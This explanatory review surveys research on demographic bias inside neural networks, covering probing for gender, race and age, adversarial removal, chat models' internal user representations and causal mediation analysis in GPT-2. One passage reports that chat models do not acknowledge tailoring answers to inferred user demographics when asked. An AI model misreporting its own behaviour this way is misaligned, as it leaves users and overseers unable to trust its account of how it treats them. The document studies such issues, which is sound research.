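# Demographic bias inside neural networks: where fairness research and the study of model internals have met

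## Fairness, bias and model internals: what a reader needs to know

Neural networks trained on human writing and records absorb demographic patterns. A language model may link some jobs with women and others with men, and a program that ranks job applicants may score the same application differently under a different name. Most research on such bias examines a system's outputs, such as what it writes or whom it accepts. A smaller body of work examines the network's internals, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers look there for traces of protected attributes, which are personal characteristics such as gender, race or age that should not drive a decision. They ask where the network holds that information, whether it affects the output, and whether they can remove it. This work combines research on discrimination by automated systems with research on how networks function,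 but it is less clear whether researchers in the two fields have come to work together.

### What an output test can establish

A language model given the words "The nurse said that" assigns a probability to every possible next word, and many models give "she" a much higher probability than "he". Nothing in the prompt gives the nurse's gender, so the difference must come from training. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this prompt to study GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. They found almost no such effect in the same network with random weights.

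An output test covers many jobs, and comparing the answers matters more than any single one. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most likely pronoun for 60 occupations in ten open models. Eight models gave "she" for a nurse, and the other two gave "he" for the nurse and practically every other job. Among the eight, OLMo-2-7B also gave "she" for a doctor, an engineer and nearly every other job, except a few trades such as carpenter and plumber. Gemma-2-9B gave "she" for the nurse but "he" for the doctor and the engineer. The same answer about the nurse therefore reflects something close to a general default in OLMo-2-7B and a familiar stereotype in Gemma-2-9B.

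Whether a result counts as bias also depends on the standard used. Vig and colleagues treat a model as unbiased when "he" and "she" are equally likely after "nurse". Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compare a model's choices with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. A model that portrayed nurses as women in the same proportion as in the US workforce would pass the second test but fail the first.

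A model's outputs can reveal a bias without showing what caused it. Gadhia and colleagues had unusually good access, because the developers of OLMo 3 publish its training data and its intermediate versions. They collected 9,600 short life stories of workers in 15 occupations from four successive versions of the model, using prompts that did not state a gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The differences between stereotypically male and female jobs persisted throughout. The fine-tuning data offered no obvious explanation for the shift, since female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and mentions of most of the 15 occupations leaned male. The test showed at which stages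 of training the shift happened, but not what produced it.

A simple error can have several causes. In another experiment, Trinley and colleagues used passages that state one person's pronoun, mention a second person with a different pronoun, and then require the first person's pronoun again. A model that gets this wrong may be relying on an occupational stereotype or repeating the last pronoun in the text, and when both lead to "she", the output is identical. The researchers intervened inside the models and found evidence of both processes, as well as of the correct link between person and pronoun. Weakening the stereotype does little for a model that errs by repeating the last pronoun.

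### Layers, heads, neurons and directions

Current language models are almost all transformers, a network design from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the parts, and the nurse sentence is enough to follow them. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position:

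new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output

A token's representation at a given layer is the vector the network computes for it there. "Representation" can also mean the vector a network computes for a whole text or for a person.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At the word "that", a head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, transforms the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the vector for "that". This is how information about "nurse" can reach the position where the model must predict a pronoun. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

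The feedforward part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and maps the result back. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the numbers that come out of that function, while Vig and colleagues use it for any entry of a layer's representation. The term "gender neuron" can therefore mean different things in different studies.

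After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because each layer adds its output to the vector, researchers can split the score for "she" into direct contributions from individual heads and feedforward blocks. They can also overwrite one component's output while the model runs and see whether the pronoun changes.

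Much of the work on bias deals with directions rather than single components. A vector with several hundred entries is a point in a space with several hundred dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space. Gender is the textbook case:

vector("queen") ≈ vector("king") + v

where v is a vector that leads from male to female. If such a v exists, a researcher can measure how far any representation lies along it, push a representation further along it, or subtract that part altogether. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from representations, often amounts to finding a direction of this kind.

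Researchers disagree about how far models represent concepts as linear directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Some concepts do not lie along a line; several models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Experiments have also defined "gender" differently. One used the change from "king" to "queen", and another used the pronoun that follows a sentence about a nurse. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear direction has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. The same applies to claims of having found or removed "the" gender direction.

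A model needs a gender direction, or something equivalent, to continue "The actress said that" correctly, so having one is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when the representation of "nurse" or "engineer" also carries gender and this affects what the model does.

### Three criteria of fairness

Fairness research has produced many formal definitions of fairness, and three of them recur in work on model internals. To illustrate them with invented numbers, suppose a program screens 200 job applicants and someone knows which of them are qualified.

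| | Women | Men | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 60 | |
| Invitations to qualified applicants | 30 | 45 | |
| Invitations to unqualified applicants | 3 | 2 | |
| Invitations as a share of all applicants | 33% | 47% | Statistical parity: fails |
| Invitations as a share of qualified applicants | 75% | 75% | Equal true-positive rates: holds |
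| Decisions that flip when only the stated gender changes | 6 | 6 | Counterfactual fairness: fails |

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires that P(invited | woman) = P(invited | man). Hardt, Price and Srebro raise two objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A firm could satisfy it by inviting qualified men and random women in equal proportions. It also rules out a perfect screen whenever the groups differ in the outcome. For example, inviting exactly the 40 qualified women and the 60 qualified men would violate parity.

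Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only the people who deserve a positive decision: P(invited | woman, qualified) = P(invited | man, qualified). Each side is a true-positive rate, and the difference between them is the true-positive-rate gap, which is zero in the table. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues estimated that a lender who met this condition would keep 92.8% of the maximum profit, against 69.8% under demographic parity. However, the criterion relies on an accurate record of who was qualified. If past managers underrated qualified women, a screen that matches their judgments equally well for both groups can still pass.

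Counterfactual fairness requires that the output for each person stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. In the table, six rejected women would have been invited if they were men, and six invited men would have been rejected if they were women. True-positive rates can still be equal if the qualified women happened to have stronger applications than the qualified men, which would offset the penalty in the totals.

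*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formalised the idea using a causal model of the world. Its test is more demanding than changing the protected attribute alone, because everything the attribute causes must change with it. In the paper's example, a car insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them without ever looking at race. Deleting the protected attribute from the data therefore does not make a decision fair. In a linear version of this example, the counterfactually fair formula includes race as well as colour, so that it can correct for a preference for red cars that has nothing to do with aggressive driving.

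Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that an algorithm which satisfies the formal definition of counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. If so, the objections to parity also apply to the formal criterion. They don't apply to the simple swap test, because a screen could ignore gender, pass every swap, and still invite fewer women if fewer of the women who applied were qualified.

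Tests on language models usually just change "he" to "she", or one name to another, and compare the results. This is the natural choice of the three for the nurse sentence, which has no correct pronoun and therefore no true-positive rate to compute.

Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from outcomes, which is probably the best theoretical reason to look beyond them. They construct two scenarios. In one, the most accurate credit score uses the protected attribute, or a stand-in such as the language a family speaks at home. In the other, the most accurate score is income, which determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between groups. The first looks much more like profiling than the second. Yet the joint statistics of score, repayment and group are identical, so any test that uses only those three must give the same result for both. Access to the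 score's inputs does not settle the matter either, unless someone assumes what the inputs mean and what causes what. Examining a network's internals can narrow the possibilities in the same way, but a person still has to judge what an internal variable represents and whether a decision may depend on it.

### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

The association in the nurse sentence can cause two kinds of harm. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, such as jobs or credit. A representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. A model that always makes the nurse a woman causes representational harm by repeating a stereotype. The same association causes allocational harm if it lowers a woman's rank among candidates for an engineering job.

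Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, sorted 146 papers on bias in language technology by the harms that motivated them and the harms their methods addressed. Thirty papers gave allocational harms as a motive, but only four had a technique for measuring or reducing them. In 16% of the papers, the stated motives paired a representational harm, such as stereotyping, with a more distant allocational one, typically in résumé filtering. Many of those papers cited the distant harm without measuring it. That gap matters for work on model internals, where a change in a representation is the easiest thing to measure but people often care about a decision. But Blodgett and colleagues also want researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. That requires clear definitions of those harms, and *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using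 Speech Act Theory* (2025) finds that existing definitions are often too loose and sometimes confuse what a system does with its effect on people.

### Who does the research, and what would count as collaboration

Three groups of researchers appear in this history. Fairness researchers study discrimination by automated systems and publish at the conferences FAccT and AIES and in the ethics tracks of language conferences. Natural language processing (NLP) interpretability is the academic study of language models' internals that grew up around the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and their BlackboxNLP workshop, first held in 2018. Safety-motivated interpretability, often called "mechanistic interpretability", is the work of people who took up the same subject out of concern about dangerous AI. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the two interpretability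 groups came to work separately on similar problems. It classifies papers by their lead authors' background because the two groups' methods overlap too much to tell them apart. NLP interpretability produced most of the early studies of demographic bias in model internals, and Yonatan Belinkov, a co-author of the GPT-2 study, is a founder of BlackboxNLP. Describing "two communities", fairness and interpretability, is therefore a simplification. The safety-motivated group began studying bias later. The appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports how the AI company Anthropic adjusted a feature related to gender bias inside a model and had the model complete a sentence about a nurse.

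An interest in the same sentence is weak evidence that the two fields collaborate. Repeated joint authorship is stronger evidence than a single shared paper, which may come from a chance meeting or one student's project. Shared venues also count if people from both fields regularly publish or review there. Citations need to run in both directions. In interpretability research, Vig and colleagues used the principle of counterfactual fairness from Kusner and colleagues' fairness research. Influence in the other direction would mean fairness researchers using findings about model internals in their own arguments. Tools and data can also pass between the fields without their makers meeting. The GPT-2 experiments in 2020 took their professions from a list in a 2016 study of bias in word vectors, and in 2026 Gadhia and colleagues drew theirs from a pool partly built from that list. The most demanding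 test is whether an auditor, an employer or a model developer changes what they do because of something found inside a network.

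## Probes that read gender, race and age from a model's representations

The most direct way to look for a protected attribute inside a network is to predict it from the numbers the network computes. A researcher runs texts by people of known gender through the network, records a representation of each text, and trains a probe to tell the two groups apart, leaving the network unchanged. If the probe also works on new texts, the representations contain information correlated with gender. It is harder to establish what that information is, and harder still to show that the network uses it.

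### What a probe's accuracy means

Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the representation h by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(woman) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For example, an invented representation of three numbers, h = (0.8, −0.5, 0.2), with weights w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) and b = −0.4, gives a total of 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 1.4, or a probability of about 0.80. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the known labels as well as possible. Some probes add a hidden layer between input and output, which lets them detect more complicated patterns.

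Suppose men wrote 600 of 1,000 texts and women wrote 400, and a probe correctly labels the author's gender for 720 of them. Its accuracy is 72%, only 12 points above the 60% that a rule would get by always answering "man". That 60% is called the majority-class baseline. The 1,000 texts must be held-out data, meaning texts not used to train the probe, because a probe with hundreds of weights can partly memorise its training examples.

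Accuracy on held-out texts can still be misleading if the same people also wrote the training texts. The probe may recognise a person by a favourite topic or phrase and reproduce that person's label without detecting gender. A researcher can check for this by giving each author a random label, A or B in the same 60:40 proportion, and training the same kind of probe on those labels. If it reaches 68%, recognising authors could account for 8 of the 12 points, leaving only 4 as evidence about gender.

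Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced this kind of check for probes that identify parts of speech. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word appears, so a probe can solve it only by memorising the words. On representations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, although both did about equally well on the real task. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. High accuracy also didn't require training the layers that combine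 words into a context. With random weights in those layers, a linear probe still got 96.3% of the real tags right.

Other researchers measure how easily a probe learns rather than how accurate it is. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes an example from Voita and Titov (2020). Accuracy was similar on real and random tags, at 97.5% and 91.9%, but encoding the labels using the representations took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Researchers motivated by safety have since adopted control tasks from NLP interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents them as a baseline for probes.

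### Tweets, an adversary and a fresh attacker

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, worried about credit, insurance and hiring systems that read text. They knew of no suitable public data for those tasks, so they trained small networks on two harmless ones, predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative and predicting whether it mentioned another user. In each case, an encoder turned the tweet into a vector and a classifier made the prediction from that vector. Neither task is inherently connected with race, gender or age, and the researchers selected tweets so that each demographic group made up half of every class. They therefore counted any probe accuracy above 50% as leakage.

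The gender and age labels covered 436 Twitter users and came from their names, photographs and LinkedIn profiles. The race labels came from a corpus of tweets that Su Lin Blodgett helped to supply, in which an algorithm had estimated each author's race from location and wording. These labels mostly separate African-American English from Standard American English, so a probe that predicts "race" in this experiment is largely predicting dialect.

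Without any countermeasure, a probe recovered race from the sentiment network's vectors with 64.5% accuracy. When the researchers skewed the training data so that sentiment and race were correlated, accuracy rose to 73.5%. They also tested DeepMoji, an encoder that others had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. Probes recovered race from its vectors with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%.

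They then tried to hide the attributes with adversarial training. This adds a second classifier, the adversary, which learns to predict race from the encoder's vector while the encoder learns to make it fail. The encoder minimises

task loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ sets how much weight hiding the attribute gets. After 50 passes through the data the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than a coin toss, and race seemed to have gone. But the researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call an attacker, on the same tweets. It had exactly the same design as the adversary and reached 56.0%.

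| Attribute and main task | Classifier trained directly on the tweets | Attacker, ordinary network | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race, mentions | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender, mentions | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, mentions | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The gap probably arises because the encoder only has to defeat the current adversary at each training step, while the attacker trains on fixed vectors. Rare words probably also contributed, because the encoder had seen them too seldom to adjust to them. Tweets that at least nine of ten attackers labelled correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Larger adversaries, a higher adversarial weight λ and multiple adversaries all helped in some settings, but none removed the leakage. The best result for race in the sentiment network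 was an attacker accuracy of 54.8%, with five adversaries. At λ = 5, the sentiment classifier's accuracy dropped to chance.

The patterns the attackers had learned from these tweets might not indicate gender or age in other text. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, distinguishes three kinds of pattern. Some, like the phrase "as a mother", indicate gender almost anywhere. Others vary with the topic. The word "bling", for example, might indicate one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. The third kind are accidents of a finite dataset. To find out which kind the attackers used, the researchers repeated the mention experiment and tested the attackers on authors absent from the training data, then on text from elsewhere.

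| Test data | Gender, ordinary | Gender, adversarial | Age, ordinary | Age, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| New Twitter sample, 100 authors | 50.9% | 52.6% | – | – |
| Another labelled Twitter set | 51.6% | 50.7% | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

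The attackers still beat chance within the original collection, even on new authors. In other collections their accuracy fell to about 50%, apart from one odd result for age in blogs. This happened with both the ordinary and the adversarial networks, so the attackers learned little that applied to other text, even from the supposedly biased networks. Twenty-eight volunteers did no better when they rated the tweets whose authors' gender the attackers had predicted most confidently; their ratings of men's and women's tweets did not differ significantly. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the patterns were spurious and would not bias the network's decisions on new data.

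That conclusion applies only to gender and age in the mention task, the only cases they tested. The two additional Twitter sets had no age labels, so the failures for age all come from other kinds of text. They also applied the existing attackers to the new text instead of training new ones on it, so it is unknown whether a newly trained attacker would find a different pattern.

Two parts of the 2018 result still hold. The first is that an adversary's failure during training does not show that the attribute is gone, and Barrett and colleagues call their own findings "orthogonal" to that point. The second is the race result, because the follow-up did not retest it and the original attackers had already passed one test on new material. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, their accuracy was 59.7%, higher than before. However, those tweets came from the same corpus, with the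 same labels based partly on wording. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that a network trained to recognise sentiment kept traces of dialect that adversarial training did not remove, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The 2018 figures for gender and age are poor evidence of anything beyond their own dataset.

### Information can be present and unused

Even if a probe passes all these tests and finds gender in new authors, samples and domains, the network might not use that information. For example, a representation of a job application could carry the applicant's gender along one direction, while the classifier applied to it gives that direction a weight of zero. A probe would find gender there with high accuracy, but erasing that direction would not change any decision.

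The main objection to probing is that a probe can extract a property the model doesn't use, and experiments support this. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests with synthetic data in which probes extracted a property with high accuracy even though it was useless for the network's task. The paper concludes that researchers should not use probes to identify the information a model relies on. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains that a model can use a property only if it is in principle extractable from the representation, but that extractability doesn't guarantee use.

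The objection therefore weakens a positive result much more than a negative one. Elazar and Goldberg prove that, in their balanced setting, a network's decisions satisfy statistical parity and equal opportunity if no classifier can recover the attribute from its representation. This gives fairness researchers a good reason to want a representation without the attribute. It doesn't show that a network uses the attribute whenever a classifier can recover it, though the paper comes close to inferring this when it suggests that networks with leakage "likely condition on" demographics. Negative results also need careful interpretation, since a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible classifier would find.

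To show that a model uses a property such as gender, a researcher has to change something inside the network and look at the output. One option is to erase the property and see whether the model does worse at its task. Elazar and others did this in 2021 and found, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* recounts, that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance to the task. Another option is to intervene on individual components, as Vig and colleagues did in GPT-2.

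### What a chat model infers about its user

Guesses about a user can help a chat model tailor its answers, for example by explaining something differently to a child or recommending different films to an older user. These guesses also interest AI safety researchers. *Language Models Model Us*, a forum post from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, reports that GPT-3.5 could infer demographic facts about essay writers from their text alone, and discusses why that might be worrying. A model's own account of what it infers is unreliable. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) cites evidence that models do not report tailoring their answers when asked, and therefore uses linear probes.

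In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed users the output of such probes next to their conversation with a chatbot. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could change the displayed values, which altered the corresponding representation inside the model. The project used separate probes for reading these attributes and for steering the model. The reading probes used the model's state after a prompt about the user and were 94% to 98% accurate. The control probes, which steered the model, used its state at the end of the user's message and were 91% to 96% accurate.

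Those accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. The training conversations were synthetic, with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat playing users of a given age, gender, education or status. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using a language model. It was 92% to 98% accurate. Every reading probe's accuracy fell within the classifier's margin of error, and every control probe scored lower than the classifier. For gender, the reading probe was 94% accurate and the classifier 92%.

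The wording classifier relied partly on the style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90%. Because the conversations were designed to make the user's attribute obvious, the probe scores can't show whether the chat model forms its own representation of the user. Garg's reanalysis of a different experiment provides an example of more convincing evidence. Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers, were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a wording classifier trained on the same comparisons performed at chance.

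Later work has extended the approach. Chen (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You*, studies several open chatbots and also measures how changing the user representation affects their answers. It again uses synthetic conversations because real user data are scarce. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) uses 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users state their gender, race and class outright, and reports that models also encode demographics they infer from indirect cues. Its categories are coarse: male or female, Black or White, rich or poor.

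Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with demographic hints such as cultural references or slang and one with neutral filler, and then asked five models for film recommendations. For each pair, they measured how far the hints shifted the model's representation and how far they changed its recommendations, rather than measuring probe accuracy. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White changed none. In the Black and child conditions, larger internal shifts tended to accompany larger changes in recommendations. The strongest correlation was 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B. Removing the direction of the shift during generation often suppressed the change in recommendations, which is better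 evidence than any probe score that the models use the demographic information.

### Internal estimates of a user's competence

All of these chat studies examine whether an internal trace explains behaviour that people can already see. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, August 2026) looks for the opposite case, a model whose answers seem fair but which still treats groups differently in its representations. It studies three open chat models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

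Their measure is not a trained probe. They wrote one set of sentences in which users present themselves as experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another in which they present themselves as novices. The difference between the average representations of the two sets gives an expertise vector e. The expertise score of any prompt is then how far the representation h of its last token lies along that vector:

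E = h · e / |e|

To see whether this score differs between groups, they had GPT-5 write 100 work questions for each of 20 common occupations and added a sentence about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman." Some prompts also gave the user's occupation. Each model answered every question five times, giving 10,000 answers per demographic group. They measured behaviour by the reading level of the answers, averaging two standard formulas based on sentence length, word length and the share of uncommon words. They reasoned that a model that takes a user for an expert will answer in more complex language.

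The score does respond to competence. It was higher in nearly all occupations when the user's job matched the question, and higher for adults than for children. College graduates scored higher than people without college, except in Gemma-2-2B. To test causation, Fuentes and Mueller added a multiple of e to the representation at a middle layer while the model wrote its answer. Pushing towards "expert" raised the answer's reading level and pushing towards "novice" lowered it, by amounts that varied with the occupation.

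They repeated the test on a hiring task adapted from Karvonen and Marks. The model read one of 111 résumés for an IT job, with a name that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and answered yes or no. The table gives the share of yes answers.

| Model | Pushed towards novice | No intervention | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
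| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

A second vector, built from résumés that suited the job and résumés that did not, cut Llama-3-8B's rate to 2.7%. This low rate is less surprising because the researchers had picked the layer and position where the vector most favoured "yes" over "no".

Fuentes and Mueller's main finding is that demographic details alone change the expertise score. In Gemma-2-2B, White and Black users scored higher than Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma-2-9B, low-income, Hispanic and Black users scored high, and White men scored considerably lower than Black or Hispanic women, contrary to the usual stereotypes about competence. Reading level hardly varied with race or gender. They conclude from these results that behavioural tests underestimate the associations inside a model.

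The paper's own statistics make that conclusion hard to accept for race and gender. According to the caption of its main figure, there were no significant differences between gender or racial groups. For the hiring task, the text says that the internal signals differ across groups, but the appendix reports no significant difference. Gemma-2-2B's average scores for the four groups ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. Income did affect the expertise score, but it also affected reading level, with more complex answers for high-income users in most occupations, so a behavioural test had already detected that bias. The best remaining evidence for hidden bias is the significant gaps the paper reports between groups within single occupations. However, with 20 occupations, several pairs of groups and three models, some such gaps would appear by chance.

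The behavioural tests were also not very sensitive. Gemma-2-2B accepted between 46.8% and 50.5% of the résumés depending on the group. With 111 résumés in each group, the margin of error was about nine points either way, so the test could easily miss a real gap of a few points. Reading level is only one way a model can treat users differently, and the appendix does report a small racial difference there, with slightly more complex answers for Asian users. A model that passes these tests may still discriminate in ways that a larger or better-chosen behavioural test would reveal without examining the model's internals.

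The steering results are the firmest part of the study, but they show how deliberately changing the expertise direction can affect decisions. In Llama-3-8B, steering towards "novice" more than halved the hiring rate. Without intervention, however, the candidates the model rejected had slightly higher expertise scores on average than those it accepted (0.17 against 0.16), so higher estimated expertise does not explain its ordinary hiring decisions.

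## Causal mediation analysis of gender bias in GPT-2

Probes cannot show which information a network uses, so Vig and colleagues altered parts of GPT-2 while it ran and measured how the probabilities of "he" and "she" changed. They took their definitions from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the version they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, argues that gender bias in GPT-2 is sparse, meaning that a few components account for most of it. The longer article adds that the bias is synergistic and decomposable, but the evidence for these two claims is weaker than the words suggest.

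### A drug, an aspirin and a hiring decision

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through aspirin, which is the mediator. The total effect compares recovery with and without the drug. For the natural direct effect, each patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the natural indirect effect, each patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug.

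An ordinary clinical trial cannot measure the last two effects, because nobody knows how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated. This problem does not arise with a neural network, because a researcher can run it on two versions of a sentence, record every internal value, and combine values from the two runs at will.

Pearl also applied the definitions to sex discrimination in hiring, with the applicant's qualifications as the mediator. Courts care about the direct effect, which is whether the employer would have decided differently if the applicant had been of the other sex and everything else had been the same. In GPT-2, a direct effect is whatever reaches the output without passing through the component under study, so the same bias can be direct with respect to one neuron and indirect with respect to another. Neither term implies a judgment about discrimination,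 as it does in the hiring case.

### The bias ratio and the three effects

Vig and colleagues measure bias in a prompt u as a ratio of two probabilities:

y(u) = P(anti-stereotypical word | u) / P(stereotypical word | u)

For "The nurse said that", the bias measure is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". A value below 1 means the model favors the stereotypical pronoun, and a value above 1 means it favors the anti-stereotypical one. The researchers then replace the profession with a word whose definition specifies the gender opposite to the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". They call this change "set-gender" and the unchanged sentence "null".

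| Prompt | P(he) | P(she) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the proportional change in y:

total effect = y(set-gender) / y(null) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

In other words, the ratio of "he" to "she" is over 90 times as high after "man" as after "nurse". The other two effects also depend on a mediator z, which can be a neuron, an attention head or a group of either:

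natural direct effect = y(set-gender, with z as in null) / y(null) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(null, with z as in set-gender) / y(null) − 1

The published figures are averages of these quantities over many prompts.

### Measuring the indirect effect by activation patching

To measure the indirect effect of one neuron on the nurse prompt, a researcher runs the model three times:

1. Run "The man said that" and save the neuron's value at the word "man".
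2. Run "The nurse said that" and record the ratio of "he" to "she".
3. Run "The nurse said that" again, but overwrite the neuron's value at "nurse" with the saved one. Later layers compute their results from the new value, and the researcher records the new ratio.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.28. The indirect effect is then 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1. Measuring the direct effect requires the opposite replacement, putting the neuron's value from "nurse" into the run on "man". If that run gives a ratio of 12.6, the direct effect is 12.6 / 0.14 − 1 = 89.

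Researchers now call this procedure activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "causal mediation analysis" among its other names. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit the GPT-2 study with popularising causal work on model internals.

For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences and a different intervention, changing "she" to "he". One prompt reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and it can continue with "was caring", which makes "she" the nurse, or "was screaming", which makes "she" the farmer. Here y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring". The researchers save a head's attention weights from the sentence with "he" and insert them into the sentence with "she",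 which changes how much the head draws from each earlier word when it processes the pronoun. This tests how the model connects a pronoun to a person, whereas the neuron experiments test what it computes at the word "nurse".

### Prompts, models and total effects

The neuron experiments combined 17 templates, such as "The X said that" and "The X was fired because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The attention experiments used Winobias and Winogender, two collections of sentences that test whether a system relies on stereotypes to interpret pronouns. Removing sentences in unsuitable formats left 160 development and 130 test sentences from Winobias and 44 sentences from Winogender.

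They also filtered these sentences by their results. For each model, they dropped every sentence with a negative total effect, then the quarter of the remaining sentences with the smallest total effects. The main analyses use the sentences that were left. For GPT-2 small, these were 87 of the 160 Winobias development sentences.

| Model | Parameters | Winobias, filtered | Winobias, all | Winogender, filtered | Professions |
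|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 million | 0.07 | – | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 million | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

The filter matters most for the distilled model, a compressed version of GPT-2, where it kept 61 of the 160 sentences. This implies that about half of the original effects went against the stereotype. The average effect over all 160 sentences was 0.01, so the model showed practically no bias on this test.

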